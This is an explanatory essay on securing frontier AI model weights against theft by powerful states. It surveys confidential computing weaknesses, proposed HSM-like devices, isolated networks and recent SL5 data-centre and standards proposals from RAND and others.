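The condition on physical attacks has proved as important as Nevo and his co-authors suggested. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a machine to recover secret keys from Intel's and AMD's server TEEs. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, and the researchers showed that they could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs. A forged attestation is especially dangerous for weights because a key management system that accepts it will send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

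Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks. Some sellers also warn their customers. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, lists side channels and attacks that require deep physical access among the risks its service does not fully eliminate.

A developer that keeps its models in its own data centres can partly make up for the weakness with guards, locks, cameras and searches. It has no such control when a model runs on the premises of a customer, who owns the building, employs the guards and can open the server. Nvidia promotes its architecture for this use.

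## Hardware that would never release the weights

On a customer's premises, the machine itself has to protect the weights. Nevo and his co-authors proposed a machine for SL5, the level meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They modelled it on the devices that guard the internet's most important cryptographic keys.

### What an ordinary HSM does

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. The chain of signatures behind that certificate ends at a root certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers accept without further proof. A thief with a copy of the authority's private signing key could forge certificates for fake versions of almost any website.

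The authority therefore keeps the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates the key internally. Staff send the HSM the data for a new certificate, and it returns a signature. No command makes it output the key in readable form, so an authority can use a key for many years without anyone seeing it. Better HSMs also erase their secrets if someone tries to open the case.

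The HSMs on the market protect keys but can't hold or run a frontier model. Nevo and his co-authors wanted "HSM-like" devices that would store the weights, run the model inside and return only the results, but they knew of no existing implementation. OPAQUE's more recent Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

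### How the device differs from confidential computing

The 2024 report also calls the protected interior of the proposed device a TEE, which makes the device easy to confuse with confidential computing. It is best understood as a much stricter form of confidential computing.

| | Confidential computing (SL4) | HSM-like device for weights (SL5) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights stay | In storage, encrypted; only the TEE has the key | Only inside the device |
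| What enforces the limits | Audited code that the developer has signed | The hardware, in addition to signed code |
| Physical protection | Some protection against physical attacks | A state-of-the-art tamperproof enclosure |
| Fine-tuning | No provision for it; the code runs inference and outputs the response | Allowed, with limits on the loss function and other settings |

With confidential computing, a thief could take the encrypted weights and store them until someone obtained the key. Keeping the weights inside the device removes this weakness because there is no encrypted file to take. Hardware limits also protect against an insider who signs a program that leaks the weights, because software can't output them through a circuit that has no path for doing so. But engineers can't easily repair a mistake in a circuit after manufacture, so SL5 calls for formal verification of the critical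 components, meaning a mathematical proof that each one matches its specification.

The fine-tuning limits are meant to stop an engineer from using a loss function that reveals the weights one at a time. Nevo and his co-authors require that nobody be able to extract the weights, even with all the fine-tuning and inference requests a device would normally handle in its lifetime.

At 50 tokens per second per conversation and 16 bits per token, a device that held one conversation continuously for five years would output about 16 GB, a small fraction of a one-terabyte model. With 100 simultaneous conversations, it would output about 1.6 terabytes, more than the whole model. The designers of a busy device, like the operators of a popular chatbot, therefore can't rely on output volume alone to rule out extraction.

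The specification for the enclosure mistakenly calls for conformity with "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) sets out only four levels for this US government standard. The highest, Level 4, requires an enclosure that detects attempts to break in from any direction and erases the secrets in response. The error weakens the proposal only slightly, because Nevo and his co-authors added that the standard might not be sufficient and that developers should get specialised advice from national security agencies. But a company could not tell from the report what to ask for when ordering such an enclosure.

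### The argument from root keys

Nevo and his co-authors thought this approach "far more robust" than any other in their report, and they based that judgement partly on the history of root keys. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some extremely sensitive secrets, such as root keys, have to be in use to provide a service at scale.
2. HSMs protect these secrets by letting people use them without reading them.
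3. Model weights are also extremely sensitive, and most people who work with them don't need to read them.
4. A device that treats weights as an HSM treats keys would therefore protect them better than the alternatives.

The keys that subordinate certificate authorities use to issue everyday certificates are a closer match for a commercial model than root keys are. Both kinds of key sit in HSMs, but the subordinate keys are used around the clock. Root keys are normally kept offline and brought out occasionally to sign the subordinate authorities' keys.

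Nevo and his co-authors gave no figures on how often state attackers have tried and failed to steal keys from HSMs, and relied more on the design of the proposed device. It offers attackers fewer ways in, and no person or group can reach the weights except through a few fixed operations. Its enclosure resists physical attack, and staff have fewer settings to get wrong and fewer policies to neglect. These are good reasons to want such a device, and none of them depends on the example of HSMs.

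They also acknowledged that the device would not stop an intruder from abusing its permitted functions. An intruder who can send requests to a certificate authority's HSM can get it to sign false certificates without learning the key, and an intruder with access to the proposed device could similarly misuse the model without obtaining the weights.

The comparison is weakest on size. A 4,096-bit signing key is about two billion times smaller than a one-terabyte model, so it fits easily on one small chip that exchanges little data with other chips. The model needs several GPUs with very fast links between them. In Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, each GPU's links can carry 1.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.6 in the newer Rubin racks, according to VentureBeat.

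The designer then has to decide where to put the enclosure. If it surrounds a single chip, the chip needs an outlet fast enough to send the complete model to another chip in about a second. An attacker could use that outlet by connecting a false device that passes as the other chip. If the enclosure surrounds the whole rack, the fast links stay inside, but heavy power cables and cooling pipes would have to pass through the walls of a tamperproof cabinet, and technicians could not open it to replace a failed part.

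Keys also change much less often than models. An authority may keep a root key for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months and fine-tune them in between. Hardware built around one model's architecture might be obsolete before it shipped. Cryptographers design signature schemes so that signatures don't reveal the key, but neural networks aren't designed to keep their answers from revealing the weights.

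Root keys are therefore good evidence that people can use a secret at scale without having access to it, but their example does little to show that engineers can build hardware that protects a frontier model's weights this way at a reasonable cost.

### What the designers would still have to decide

Nevo and his co-authors acknowledged that much was unsettled, and most of the open questions they listed are trade-offs between security and usefulness. One is how much flexibility to allow in the model's architecture and loss function. A device that accepts any architecture is close to a general-purpose computer and gives an attacker much the same opportunities.

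Another question is whether one device should be allowed to copy its weights to another. A popular model needs many devices, and a company may want to add more within hours when demand rises. Copying makes that possible, but it requires a device to release its weights, which it was supposed to be unable to do. The receiving device would have to prove that it was genuine, and the 2025 attacks on attestation showed that attackers can sometimes forge such proofs. Without copying, staff would have to load the weights onto every device in a secure facility and then drive it to the data centre.

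Training inside the devices raises further problems, because chips that train a model together must keep their copies of the weights synchronised, and the gradients they exchange might reveal the weights. If training there proves infeasible, Nevo and his co-authors would have the developer train the model in an isolated network and load the weights onto the devices within it. Only those devices would be allowed to leave the network with the weights inside.

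### A completely isolated network

SL5 also allows developers to keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nevo and his co-authors expected developers to use such a network for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights, and to use HSM-like devices for all production work, including public services, a company's internal use and models on customers' premises. A developer that trains and sells models would therefore need both.

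Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and such transfers should be rare. The data must be encrypted and carried on media that are easy to destroy and can hold no more than 1% of the weights. For a one-terabyte model the limit is 10 GB, which allows a DVD but rules out a standard Blu-ray disc. The total across all forms of communication may not exceed 50 GB a month.

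This cap of 50 GB a month is surprisingly loose. For a one-terabyte model, SL4 suggests a limit of about 50 GB a *year* on continuous connections such as network cables. The monthly cap lets out as much data as giving 50 researchers 1 GB each, so a thief who could fill every disc with weights would have the full model in 20 months. The isolated network's security depends heavily on the reviewers, who can check a table of results but can't tell encrypted weights from other random-looking numbers. If nobody raises the cap, a larger model would take longer to steal.

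### What Nevo asked for in 2025

In 2024, Nevo and his co-authors wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies needed more research and development before they could run production models at that level. They also said they had avoided measures that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The HSM-like device does not fit this standard well, because it had a long list of open questions. It was a proposal for development that no company could have bought or deployed.

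The 2024 report covered only what AI companies could do. A year later, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argued that companies would not do enough by themselves. They bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. He proposed that the White House coordinate a national programme over the next two to three years.

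He made several requests concerning hardware:

- The government should pay to bring anti-tamper and emission-control technology into ordinary chip design, and its agencies should license or release relevant technology of their own, some of which they had previously kept secret.
- The cybersecurity agency CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should run testbeds where specialists attack AI hardware.
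- The National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA should fund or join research on components and whole clusters that resist advanced physical and side-channel attacks, and on better confidential computing and attestation.
- The Commerce Department should trace the supply chains of AI hardware from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes where someone might tamper with it.

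He wanted the research to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5 of nine. At that level, engineers have tested the components in realistic conditions but don't yet have a finished product. Even a successful programme could have left companies with years of work.

For facilities, Nevo recommended a feasibility study, then small government pilots that would run models but not train them from scratch, and finally full-scale SL5 data centres. The government would own these and run them through public-private partnerships, as it does its national laboratories. He put their cost at tens of billions of dollars but gave no separate figure for the hardware research.

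The proposal changed the 2024 position by moving much of the responsibility from companies to the government and by separating the development of SL5 from its adoption. Nevo called the aim "optionality", meaning that the country should have the tools ready even if it didn't use all of them immediately. The most concrete and expensive part of the plan was a building. The proposal doesn't mention the HSM-like device by name, although the cluster-level security he asked for could include it.

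IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, drew on 21 experts and supports the request for hardware research. It concluded that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and that outsiders struggle to study it because the designs are proprietary. It made a more modest request, for two new programme managers at DARPA, one for AI hardware and one for physical supply chains.

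The government has since done some of the preparatory work. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft is still far from a programme to build new chips. At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

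### Data centres that RAND says are possible now

In his July 2026 interview with RAND, Nevo again talked about securing data centres rather than chips. He said his centre had given the US government and frontier laboratories recommendations for data centres that would withstand attacks by even the most capable states. He stressed that this is hard because such states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks.

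The following month, his centre at RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026). It describes SL5 facilities that would protect trained models against "the most-advanced nation-state adversaries", and concludes that organisations can build them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to verify the rules for passing data between the parts, and would leave out every feature the facility didn't need, down to individual circuits.

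This is compatible with the 2024 verdict, in which Nevo and his co-authors were considering companies that train models and sell access to them over the internet. The 2026 facility only runs finished models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints make the facility unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

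*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Steve Comer of RAND and the engineer William Young (2026), illustrates how much such a design sacrifices. For a data centre that could resist a state, Comer and Young chose a system that runs intermittently and tolerates delays, with no networking and very few people on site. A government analyst might accept such a service, but customers of a commercial chatbot would not. Comer and Young saw limited potential in the usual approach of adding security controls to general-purpose equipment.

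"Can be built today" is also a judgement about a design. RAND recommends that organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the claim has not yet been tested on a finished facility under attack. Some of the experts consulted in 2024 believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, and a design alone is unlikely to change their minds.

### The SL5 Standard and the need for better chips

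The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started work in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), covers both the building and the chip. The acknowledgements include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST (2026) put the standard on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centres.

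The building follows US rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets, with radio shielding, interlocking doors and at least two authorised people present at all times. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connections. A physical limit on bandwidth restricts how fast data can leave each enclave. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code must be tested and signed before it runs.

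Thiergart and colleagues require AI accelerators to have many of the properties that an HSM-like device would have. An accelerator must block the host server from its protected memory, encrypt its links to other accelerators, run only signed code and resist tampering wherever it handles unencrypted data. Nvidia's Blackwell falls short on physical protection, and also because it relies on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code.

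Current chips also can't stop what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a compromised server requests a series of approved operations that leak the weights only in combination. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify those. Thiergart and colleagues consider both approaches promising but don't know whether either will work for training and research, or whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

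Even a chip that met all these requirements would not be the device Nevo and his co-authors proposed, because it could still output the weights if someone signed code that did so. The draft relies on the building's bandwidth limit, at the edge of the enclave, to contain the damage.

That may be enough for a laboratory that uses its most capable model internally, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They expect the value of such models to come increasingly from automated research rather than sales to customers. RAND's inference facility could serve a government in the same way. In both cases, a well-guarded building could make the HSM-like device unnecessary.

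The SL5 network has no publicly accessible components, so it would not replace the device for a public service. It also would not replace the device for a customer who wants the model in an ordinary data centre. Those uses still need protection built into the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that AI companies must work with chip makers while new chips are still being designed, because security features take years to develop and "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively".
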